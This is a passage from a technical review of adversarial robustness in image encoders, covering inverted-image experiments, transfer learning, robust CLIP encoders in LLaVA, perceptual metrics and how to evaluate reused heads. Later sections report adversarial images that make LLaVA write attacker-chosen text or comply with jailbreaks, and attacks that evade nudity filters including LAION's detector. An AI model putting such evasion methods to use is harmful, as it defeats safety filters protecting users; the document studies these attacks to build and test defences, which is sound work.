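Li and colleagues challenged both halves of the 2019 account. They argued that a truly useful feature should help a network however it is trained. So they trained networks on inverted images in four ways: supervised learning, contrastive learning, masked image modelling (filling in missing patches) and diffusion (removing noise from images).

Only supervised learning uses labels to train the extractor. For the other three, Li and colleagues added a linear head afterwards. They divided each network's accuracy on natural test images by the accuracy of the same kind of network trained on the original images, so a ratio of 1 means no accuracy was lost.

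| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust version | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust version | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust version | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust version | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Images made from a robust network's activations worked well with all four methods, while those made from an ordinary network's activations did so only with supervised learning, at least on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than real features.

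The comparison is somewhat biased against the non-robust images. Each one starts as a random photograph and can change by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, so it still looks like that photograph but has another image's label. Supervised training rewards a network for finding the faint pattern that matches the label. The other methods train the extractor without labels, which does little to make it favour the faint pattern over the photograph.

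Li's team partly answers this objection in an appendix. They made new sets of non-robust images from random noise, each designed for one of the label-free methods. A contrastive network reached 60.02% accuracy on the patterns designed for it, so labels aren't necessary for learning such patterns. A supervised network trained on the same images reached only 18.71%, which supports the claim that the patterns don't carry over. The evidence from the other two methods is weaker, because masked and diffusion networks reached only 22.19% and 31.08% on their own patterns.

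For someone who adds a new head to a robust network, it hardly matters whether these non-robust features are "real". The head normally learns from labels, and non-robust features clearly work in supervised learning, so they can make the head fragile even if they work only there. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, new networks trained on slightly altered and relabelled CIFAR-10 images classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly. Accuracy was still 43.7% when each true class had one fixed wrong label, which made the visible content misleading.

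### Was the robustness from inverted images real?

Li's team also tested whether training on the robust images produces robust networks, and two versions of their paper differ on this. In the conference version, a supervised network trained on these images had 15.71% robust accuracy under 1,000 PGD steps at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but only 3.65% under AutoAttack. That version concludes that the robustness found in 2019 was probably an illusion caused by weak attacks.

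Another version, apparently a revision, reports 18.93% under AutoAttack for the same test. It drops the suggestion of gradient masking and adds an experiment on data augmentation (random changes to training images).

| Augmentation of the inverted images | Natural accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 | Robust, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
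| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

With ordinary augmentation, the result is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD. Their claim therefore holds under AutoAttack at this budget, although the robustness is modest. If Singh and colleagues trained without augmentation, that may explain why they measured only 9.63% on the same kind of data.

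The label-free methods gained almost no robustness from training on the robust images. Under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255, contrastive networks had 0.23% robust accuracy when trained on robust images and 0.22% when trained on the originals, compared with 2.73% and 2.33% for masked networks and 2.54% and 3.41% for diffusion networks. The supervised network had 3.52%, but this figure may be too low because the revised version repeats it from the conference version.

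Li and colleagues infer that fragility comes from the training method as well as from fragile data. That seems right, but it isn't evidence that the source network's activations are fragile. A contrastive network trained on inverted images computes its own features from the pixels without using the robust extractor, and nothing in its training penalises fragile features.

### Why an invertible representation can lose accuracy

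It is a puzzle, as Carletti's team noted, that robust networks keep so much detail about an image and yet classify natural images less accurately than ordinary networks. Keeping that detail also seems to conflict with the information bottleneck, a theory on which a good representation keeps what it needs to predict the label and discards the rest:

$$\min_z\; -I(z;y) + \beta\, I(z;x)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $\beta$ sets how strongly to penalise unnecessary detail about the image.

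Terzi and colleagues answer that a network can keep information without its classifier being able to use it. To separate the two, they use a quantity called effective information, which comes from earlier work by Achille and Soatto:

1. Take the trained weights $w$ and add random noise $n$, with more noise on weights that matter less to the training loss.
2. Compute the latent features with the noisy weights, $z_n = f_{w+n}(x)$.
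3. Measure how much information $z_n$ still contains about the image, $I(x; z_n)$.

The noise removes details that the loss doesn't depend on, so the information that is left is what the classifier uses. Terzi et al. argue that adversarial training reduces the amount of this information, even though the features without noise remain almost invertible.

Their theoretical support is an approximation in which effective information falls with the determinant of the Fisher information matrix $F_{z|x}$. This is better read as an intuition than as a formula for real networks, because the determinant can be zero. For one CIFAR-10 image, the matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, but with 512 latent features and simple Gaussian noise, its rank is at most 512. The determinant is therefore zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity.

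They also turned the idea into pictures. An "effective image" is the result of computing an image's features with noisy weights and then inverting them with the original weights:

$$x_{\text{eff}} = \arg\min_{x'} \left\| f_{w+n}(x) - f_w(x') \right\|_2$$

Ordinary inversion shows what the features contain, while an effective image is meant to show the part the classifier relies on. On CIFAR-10, the effective images suggested that the network strongly associated the colour green with frogs.

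Carletti and colleagues found more direct evidence that robust networks rely on colour. They replaced every pixel of each CIFAR-10 test image with the image's average colour. An ordinary ResNet-18 labelled 8.00% of these single-colour images correctly, which is no better than guessing, but a robust one trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 got 16.66%. On ImageNet, adding a coloured frame five pixels wide, which covered less than 9% of the picture, reduced robust networks' accuracy by more than twice as much as ordinary networks'. An attacker with a small budget can't change an image's average colour much, so colour is a robust feature in the sense used here, even though it can be a poor guide to what the picture shows.

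### Missing information and inaccessible information

In Terzi's account, "inaccessible" means inaccessible to the original classifier. A new head receives the features without the added noise and can use any direction in them. This fits the results of Carletti's team, whose new heads usually gained natural accuracy.

But the old head's inability to use information in the latent features can explain only part of the lost accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the robust one trained at ε = 3 got 59%. A new head trained on natural images recovered about 8 of those 36 points. The rest of the information is either missing from the latent features or present in a form that no linear head can use.

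A robust model's activations can contain enough information to rebuild an image approximately, yet still be hard to classify accurately. The rebuilt image can look right to a person while lacking faint patterns that an ordinary network would have used. Even a perfectly invertible representation can be hard to classify. For example, an image's raw pixels contain all of its information, but a linear head trained on them classifies poorly.

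Terzi and colleagues' transfer experiments help show which information is easy to read. In robust and ordinary ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, they retrained the linear head and the batch normalisation before it, then measured natural accuracy on new tasks.

| New task | Robust source | Ordinary source |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 76.90% | 50.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 84.72% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.03% | 93.91% |
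| Car models | 40.47% | 50.12% |
| Bird species | 35.91% | 53.58% |
| Dog breeds | 66.25% | 88.39% |

The robust features were better for tasks unlike ImageNet, such as reading house numbers. Terzi's team take this as evidence that robust networks preserve information irrelevant to their original task. But the robust features were much worse for telling similar birds or dogs apart. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so that comparison favours the ordinary network, which was more accurate on ImageNet. Still, robust features seem to make general shapes easy to read and fine distinctions harder.

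### Why fragile features would persist

Robust networks seem to be short of capacity, so it is odd that they compute fragile features that their own heads barely use. Carletti and colleagues counted how many channels in each layer produced nearly identical activation maps, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Robust networks had more of these duplicates than ordinary ones, and the number grew with the training budget. The duplicates leave less room for features that the head doesn't need.

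The training loss penalises a fragile direction only as far as the head uses it, which may partly explain why fragile features remain in the latent space. But this doesn't explain how predictive fragile features got there.

Carletti and colleagues suggest that the fragile features are left over from early training. PGD has its full budget from the first step, but it follows the gradients of the current network, and in a barely trained network those gradients are a poor guide to which changes would do lasting damage. The network could learn fragile features during this period, and later training might never remove them. Carletti and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. In the robust network that Cianfarani and colleagues studied, the later layers kept changing after the early blocks had settled, which counts mildly against it. If the bias toward fragile features is irreversible, it probably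 lies in the early blocks.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposes that fragile and robust features are entangled. For example, a dog's nose is a small pattern inside the larger pattern of a dog's face. A feature that responds to the nose alone predicts "dog" well, but an attacker can add or erase the nose with a small change. If many fragile features respond to parts of larger, robust patterns, a network may be unable to learn the large patterns without also learning the small ones. The alternative is that fragile features respond to separate quirks of the dataset.

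Researchers trained classifiers on adversarial images whose new labels matched only the small changes, so the classifiers should have learned only fragile features. They tested these classifiers on images inverted from a robust network, which should contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy would be no better than chance. Because some robust information can leak into the training labels, a stricter version gave all images in a class the same wrong label, so that relying on visible content would lead to wrong answers on the test.

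| Test images | Ordinary classifier | Fragile features only, random labels | Fragile features only, fixed wrong labels | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 94.1% | 46.8% | 21.9% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, inverted | 69.2% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 10% |
| Nine ImageNet classes, original | 94.8% | 49.2% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Nine ImageNet classes, inverted | 54.6% | 28.6% | 24.4% | 11.1% |

The inverted images in the table come from a robust network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Classifiers that had learned only fragile features did better than chance on these images, clearly on the ImageNet classes but only slightly on CIFAR-10 with the stricter labels. Springer and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are entangled with robust ones. They also found that adversarial examples made with robust classifiers fool other networks more often than those made with ordinary classifiers.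 Entanglement would explain this, since an attack on a robust classifier has to alter large patterns, which would also alter the small ones inside them.

However, like the robust dataset, the experiment assumes that a robust network's activations contain only robust features. If the activations also include fragile features, inversion would copy them into the test images, and the classifiers would beat chance without any entanglement. The results therefore fit the mixed view just as well. On either reading, images rebuilt from a robust network's activations contain patterns that a classifier with only fragile features can use. The classifiers had ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't test whether entanglement preserves fragile features during adversarial training.

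Fragile features could also enter late, when adversarially trained networks overfit. Once attacks on the training images nearly always fail, training does little to discourage features that are fragile on other images. This is consistent with the network that Cianfarani's team studied, whose later layers were still changing as it overfitted, but the team's similarity measurements don't show what those changes added. Overfitting also doesn't easily explain features that the original head ignores, since the head should use any feature learned to lower the training loss.

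Researchers could compare these explanations by saving a robust network at many points during training and fitting two new heads at each point, one on natural images and one on attacked images. The difference in the heads' robust accuracy would indicate how much the head trained on natural images relies on fragile features. If these features are left over from weak early attacks, the difference should appear in the first epochs and persist. If the network memorises them late, the difference should grow once the loss on attacked validation images starts to rise. If entanglement is the cause, there should be a difference at every stage after the network has learned the larger patterns. Researchers could also test training schedules that raise the attack budget gradually, like the one Ngnawé and colleagues used for fine-tuning. If Carletti and colleagues are right, the weaker early attacks in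 these schedules should leave more fragile features behind.

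## Using a robust network's representation in other systems

Engineers can reuse a robust network without knowing why it has fragile features. How much those features matter depends on the use. An engineer who only wants higher natural accuracy on a new task can ignore attacks, but one building a filter for harmful images has to assume that people will try to get past it.

### Natural accuracy on new tasks

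When Terzi and colleagues transferred networks from ImageNet to other datasets, robust features raised natural accuracy on house numbers (SVHN) but lowered it on bird species. The robust network's advantage grew with the distance between ImageNet and the new dataset. They estimated this distance with the earth mover's distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another.

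The direction of transfer matters too. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the robust source network scored nine points higher than the ordinary one (44.92% to 35.76%), but from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 it scored almost six points lower (74.47% to 80.18%). The images in the two datasets look much alike, so visual differences can't fully explain these results. An ordinary network trained to separate 100 classes probably computes most of what a ten-class task needs, while training on ten classes requires fewer fine distinctions.

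These gaps shrink when engineers retrain more than the head. The table shows natural accuracy after transfer from CIFAR-100.

| Retrained parts | SVHN: robust / ordinary source | CIFAR-10: robust / ordinary source |
|---|---|---|
| Head and the batch normalisation before it | 70.61% / 55.60% | 74.47% / 80.18% |
| Head and all batch normalisation | 91.34% / 91.12% | 85.67% / 87.80% |
| Whole network | 96.63% / 96.60% | 94.82% / 95.20% |

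On SVHN, a 15-point advantage almost disappeared once the batch normalisation throughout the network could adapt. The choice of source therefore matters most to people who can't change the extractor.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues got more favourable results for robust features in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*. They fitted linear heads on frozen ImageNet networks for twelve tasks, and the robust networks matched or beat the ordinary ones on all of them. The robust networks reached a natural accuracy of 95.50% on CIFAR-10 and 81.16% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.29% and 60.08% for the ordinary ones. In classifying car models, the robust network reached 51.35% and the ordinary one 44.54%, whereas Terzi's team had found the robust network almost ten points worse.

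The training budget probably explains most of this disagreement. Terzi's team used an ℓ2 budget of 3 for every transfer from ImageNet, whereas Salman's team trained networks at many budgets and picked the best one for each task. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other tasks. Salman's team chose the budget on one set of random seeds and measured accuracy on another, so luck doesn't explain the result. Still, a network trained with a tiny budget is nearly an ordinary network, so the best of several budgets could hardly do much worse than ordinary training.

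Salman's team suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the differences between classes are. Suppose two classes differ only in one pixel, by an amount $\delta$. An ordinary network can use that pixel however small $\delta$ is, but a network trained to ignore every change up to $\varepsilon$ can't use it when $\delta < \varepsilon$. To test this, they shrank the images of all twelve datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Accuracy then varied with the budget in almost the same way on every dataset as on CIFAR. This fits their explanation, but shrinking also destroys detail that ordinary networks rely on, and they don't treat the test as conclusive.

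When they fine-tuned the whole network, the robust source led by 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and by at most 1.4 points on the other datasets. They did not measure robustness after transfer. An engineer who follows their advice on a fine-grained task will choose an extractor trained with a very small perturbation budget, which probably won't resist larger attacks.

Some models adapt to a new task without a new head. In in-context learning, a transformer uses a few labelled examples in its input to classify another example, without changing its weights. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that the benefit of adversarial pretraining can carry over fully in this setting. When the data form Gaussian clouds, a deep enough linear transformer pretrained this way approaches the lowest error any classifier could have under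 attack. It does so even on tasks it did not see in pretraining, and even though the labelled examples are clean.

A head trained on clean data has no such guarantee, possibly because of how its features are weighted. In the transformer, adversarial pretraining shapes the procedure that turns clean examples into a classifier, whereas a new head gets its weights from ordinary training that ignores attacks. The proof covers only this simple family of tasks, and adversarial pretraining can lower natural accuracy on them even with unlimited data.

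### Robust encoders in vision-language models

CLIP, a model released by OpenAI in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. The caption vectors act as the weights of a linear head. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the new task.

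Developers also connect CLIP's image encoder to language models, which can then describe pictures and answer questions about them. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are two such systems. An attacker can alter a picture to make these systems write whatever the attacker wants.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, compared two ways to make the image encoder robust. The older method, TeCoA, runs adversarial training on ImageNet with the caption vectors of its thousand classes as a fixed head. Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor captions. It keeps a copy of the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ and trains the new encoder $\phi$ to reproduce its features under attack:

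$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

TeCoA, which trains adversarially with a fixed head, penalises feature changes only if they alter the features' similarity to ImageNet captions, so the features can still move in other directions or change in length. FARE penalises movement in every direction. If it keeps the new features of every permitted version of an image within a distance $r$ of the original network's features for the clean image, no attack can move the new features by more than $2r$. This limits the displacement $D(x)$ whatever head is added later. In practice, training only reduces the loss on ImageNet images under a PGD attack, so whether the limit holds for other images has to be tested.

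FARE also keeps the features close to the ones that existing systems were built to use, so Schlarmann's team could swap the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. In the table, captions are scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones written by people and can exceed 100. The question scores are accuracies in percent. Each cell gives the natural score, then the scores under ℓ∞ attacks of 2/255 and 4/255.

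| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions (COCO) | Questions (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 | 63.2 / 41.0 / 31.7 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 / 53.6 / 31.0 | 71.7 / 34.9 / 23.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 | 68.3 / 40.7 / 30.5 |

A robust encoder gives the whole system some robustness, even though the language model that uses it had no adversarial training. But under attacks of size 4/255, the better FARE encoder kept only 40% of its caption score and 45% of its question-answering accuracy.

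In zero-shot classification, the same encoders' robustness varied widely across datasets. The accuracy of FARE trained at 4/255 fell under attack from 96.0% to 74.4% on STL-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart, and from 63.8% to 12.7% on car models. FARE's advantage over TeCoA at this budget was in natural accuracy, which averaged 61.1% across thirteen datasets, compared with 54.2% for TeCoA. Their robust accuracies averaged 32.4% and 31.9%, and most of that gap comes from one dataset, a two-class set of tissue images on which both encoders were guessing (50.0% natural accuracy). Without it, the robust averages are 31.0% and 30.9%.

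Schlarmann's team also tried to make LLaVA produce an exact text of the attacker's choice, such as advice to sell one's stocks. They tested six target texts on 25 images each. The attack always worked with the original CLIP, even at 2/255, and never worked with either encoder trained at 4/255. These results are too weak to support their conclusion that such stealthy attacks are no longer possible. With no successes in 150 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 2%. The result also depends on the attacker's effort, since 500-step attacks succeeded much less often than the 10,000-step attacks the team settled on. Causing any wrong answer is much easier than producing a chosen text, as the table shows.

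A robust encoder can't make up for weaknesses in the language model. In a test of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with harmful requests, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when it had the original encoder and an unaltered image, and with 13 when it had FARE. When the image was adversarially perturbed by up to 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 requests with the original encoder and 15 with FARE. At 64/255, it complied with 36 and 23, respectively. Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. FARE also made LLaVA somewhat worse at judging whether an object was in an ordinary picture, lowering its F1 score from 84.5 to 76.3.

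Researchers have not settled on the best training signal for such encoders. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) attributes TeCoA's weakness on new datasets to overfitting. It returns to text guidance but uses better text than class-name templates.

### Measuring how similar two images are

A similarity measure compares the feature vectors of two images, usually by cosine similarity. Search engines and content filters use such measures to find near-copies of known pictures. These measures have no head whose training could give extra weight to a fragile direction.

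To test a measure of image similarity, researchers ask people which of two images is more like a reference image, then count how often the measure picks the image people chose. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on NIGHTS, a dataset of such judgements, and attacked the reference image. DreamSim, the strongest earlier measure, combines three encoders fine-tuned on NIGHTS. The CLIP encoders in the table are convolutional networks.

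| Similarity measure | Natural | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
| CLIP with FARE, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Adversarial training usually lowers natural accuracy, but here accuracy rose by several points. Croce's team suggest that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people, which would help because this test measures accuracy against people's judgements. The same encoders lost natural accuracy in zero-shot classification, so the benefit depends on the task.

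The robust figures are worse on BAPPS, a second dataset made of small, distorted image patches. The FARE encoder agreed with people on 74.0% of natural comparisons and 19.0% of attacked ones, while random guessing would score 50% on either.

Croce and colleagues fine-tuned on NIGHTS using only natural images, and robust accuracy on that dataset rose from 74.3% to 85.6%. By contrast, when Hua and colleagues fine-tuned a robust transformer on natural images, it lost nearly all its robustness. Croce and colleagues used LoRA, which adds a small correction to each weight matrix without changing the original weights. They speculate that NIGHTS needs only a few features, most of them robust, and that fine-tuning reduced the influence of the rest. But for one TeCoA encoder, fine-tuning on NIGHTS lowered robust accuracy on BAPPS from 29.2% to 21.6%.

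They also built a filter for pornographic images, which gives each new picture the label of the most similar picture in a labelled collection. The attacker knew the encoder but not the collection, and used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 to make an unsafe picture resemble safe ones. The attack reduced the filter's detection rate for unsafe pictures from 99.4% to 4.2% with the original CLIP, and from 98.4% to 82.8% with the FARE encoder.

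For comparison, they attacked the detector that the organisation LAION used to clean a dataset of billions of images, which is a small trained head on an ordinary CLIP encoder. Its detection rate was 28.2% under the attack that ignored the head and 0% under an attack through the head. Testing a system only with attacks on its features can therefore make it look much safer than it is. The FARE filter's 82.8% was measured under the weaker, features-only kind of attack, and an attacker who knew the filter's collection of pictures might lower it further.

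### Predictions from intermediate layers

Some researchers have looked for robustness in the inner layers of ordinary networks instead of using a robust extractor. *Adversarially-robust probes for Deep Networks*, presented at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop on reliable machine learning from unreliable data, fits probes to the activations at each layer, using natural training images, attacked ones, or both. It reports that these probes can be significantly more robust than the network itself. But a strong attack leaves an ordinary network with almost no correct answers, so a probe could be more robust than the network and still fail on most images.

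*Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing*, a forum post, describes probes trained to detect simple concepts, such as colour, at every layer of a classifier based on CLIP. Attacks on the classifier changed the probes' outputs only in the later layers, so a disagreement between early and late probes could reveal an attack. Cianfarani and colleagues also found that natural and attacked activations stayed similar through the early layers of ordinary networks. But the attacks in the post targeted only the final label, and an attacker who knows about the early probes can target them too.

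*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined such predictions into a defence. The network takes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, and a linear head at each of several layers scores the classes. For each class, the released code rescales the scores and keeps the third highest, so that one or two fooled layers can't decide the outcome. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger attack, which reduced the defence's robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

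### Clear visualisations and fragile probes

Interpretability researchers like robust networks because their features are easier to visualize, as Engstrom and colleagues found. That does not necessarily mean that a probe for some concept, trained on such features, would be hard to fool.

Two results count against that step. The ensemble defence that Zhang's team broke had interpretable gradients, and an attack on it starting from a blank image produced recognisable features of the target class. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same combination in an earlier defence, ME-Net. The other result involves real adversarial training. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) trained ResNet-50s with one attack step instead of seven, which was about three times as fast. The features still produced images that made sense to people,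 but the networks were less robust to larger attacks than those trained with seven steps.

Visualising neurons also doesn't establish that a probe trained on them is robust. A visualisation usually shows what raises one neuron's activation, but a probe computes a weighted sum of many neurons, which can be fragile even when each neuron is robust. Visualising what raises the probe's own output would be more relevant, but attacking the probe tests its robustness directly.

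Neuroscientists often model the brain by fitting a linear readout from a network's features to brain activity. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted readouts to brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs, then searched for small changes to a photograph that changed the predicted response as much as possible. Readouts from fourteen standard networks and from adversarially trained ResNet-50s predicted the scans about equally well. However, changes too faint to see drastically altered the standard networks' predictions, while the robust networks' predictions were much more stable.

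All these readouts were clean-trained heads, so this is good news for people who put linear probes on robust features. The attack took only five steps at the main budget, however, and a stronger one might find larger shifts. The type of fitting may also have helped. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\alpha\|w\|^2$ to the average squared error, and along a latent direction with variance $\lambda$ the fitted weight is this fraction of its unpenalised value:

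$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha}$$

In the two-neuron example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the head keeps 96% of its weight on the mostly robust direction but under 2% of its weight on the fragile one, so it resists the attack. The penalty can't help if a fragile feature varies a lot on natural images. The penalty evidently did not protect the readouts on standard networks, which McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted in the same way.

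### How to check a new head

The tests above suggest a procedure for anyone who needs a reused network to resist attack.

1. **Train the head that the system will use.** The training data, the learning rate, the number of steps and any penalty on the weights should be the final ones. If the extractor will change as well, fine-tune it before the test.
2. **Attack the image through the finished system.** For a classifier, run the full AutoAttack. A similarity measure, a readout or a language model needs an attack on its own output, such as PGD with an adaptive step size. An attack on the features alone, or on the original head, isn't a substitute, as the LAION detector showed.
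3. **Check that the attack works.** With a very large budget, robust accuracy should fall to zero. More steps should make little difference, and an attack without gradients, such as Square, should not beat one that uses them. Croce's team ran all of these checks.
4. **Measure natural and robust accuracy at several budgets.** Include the training budget, at least one smaller and one larger value, and the score from giving every image the same answer.
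5. **Train a second head on attacked images and repeat the test.** Keep the extractor frozen and give both heads the same budgets. If the new task is the original one, test the original head too.

Random or unusual components require more work at the third step. The ensemble defence kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but Zhang's team reduced this to 11% by averaging gradients over the defence's random noise and by attacking a copy with a simpler rule for combining layers. They also describe a useful test of the attack itself, in which a researcher retrains the last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The attack in the original evaluation of the defence found only 60% of these examples.

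Attacks can have bugs too. An early version of Zhang's own attack made changes up to ten times larger than the budget allowed. Zhang now recommends saving the attacked images and using a separate program to check the size of the changes and score the defence on those images.

An engineer choosing between two encoders should compare them at several attack budgets, because their ranking can change with the budget. In LLaVA, the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 and the TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255 averaged 33.2 and 33.1 over four tasks under attacks of 2/255. At 4/255, TeCoA led by 24.0 to 20.1, but on natural images it trailed by 16 points.

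The second head helps locate the cause of a failure. If the clean-trained head fails under attack but the adversarially trained one is robust, the extractor is good enough and only the head's training needs to change. If both fail, the extractor itself is probably not robust on these images, as with the linear heads that Hua and colleagues trained on an ordinary network. Switching to a different source network or adversarially fine-tuning the extractor is then more promising. If both heads are about equally robust, the clean-trained one is usually the better choice, since training on attacked images tends to lower natural accuracy by a point or two.
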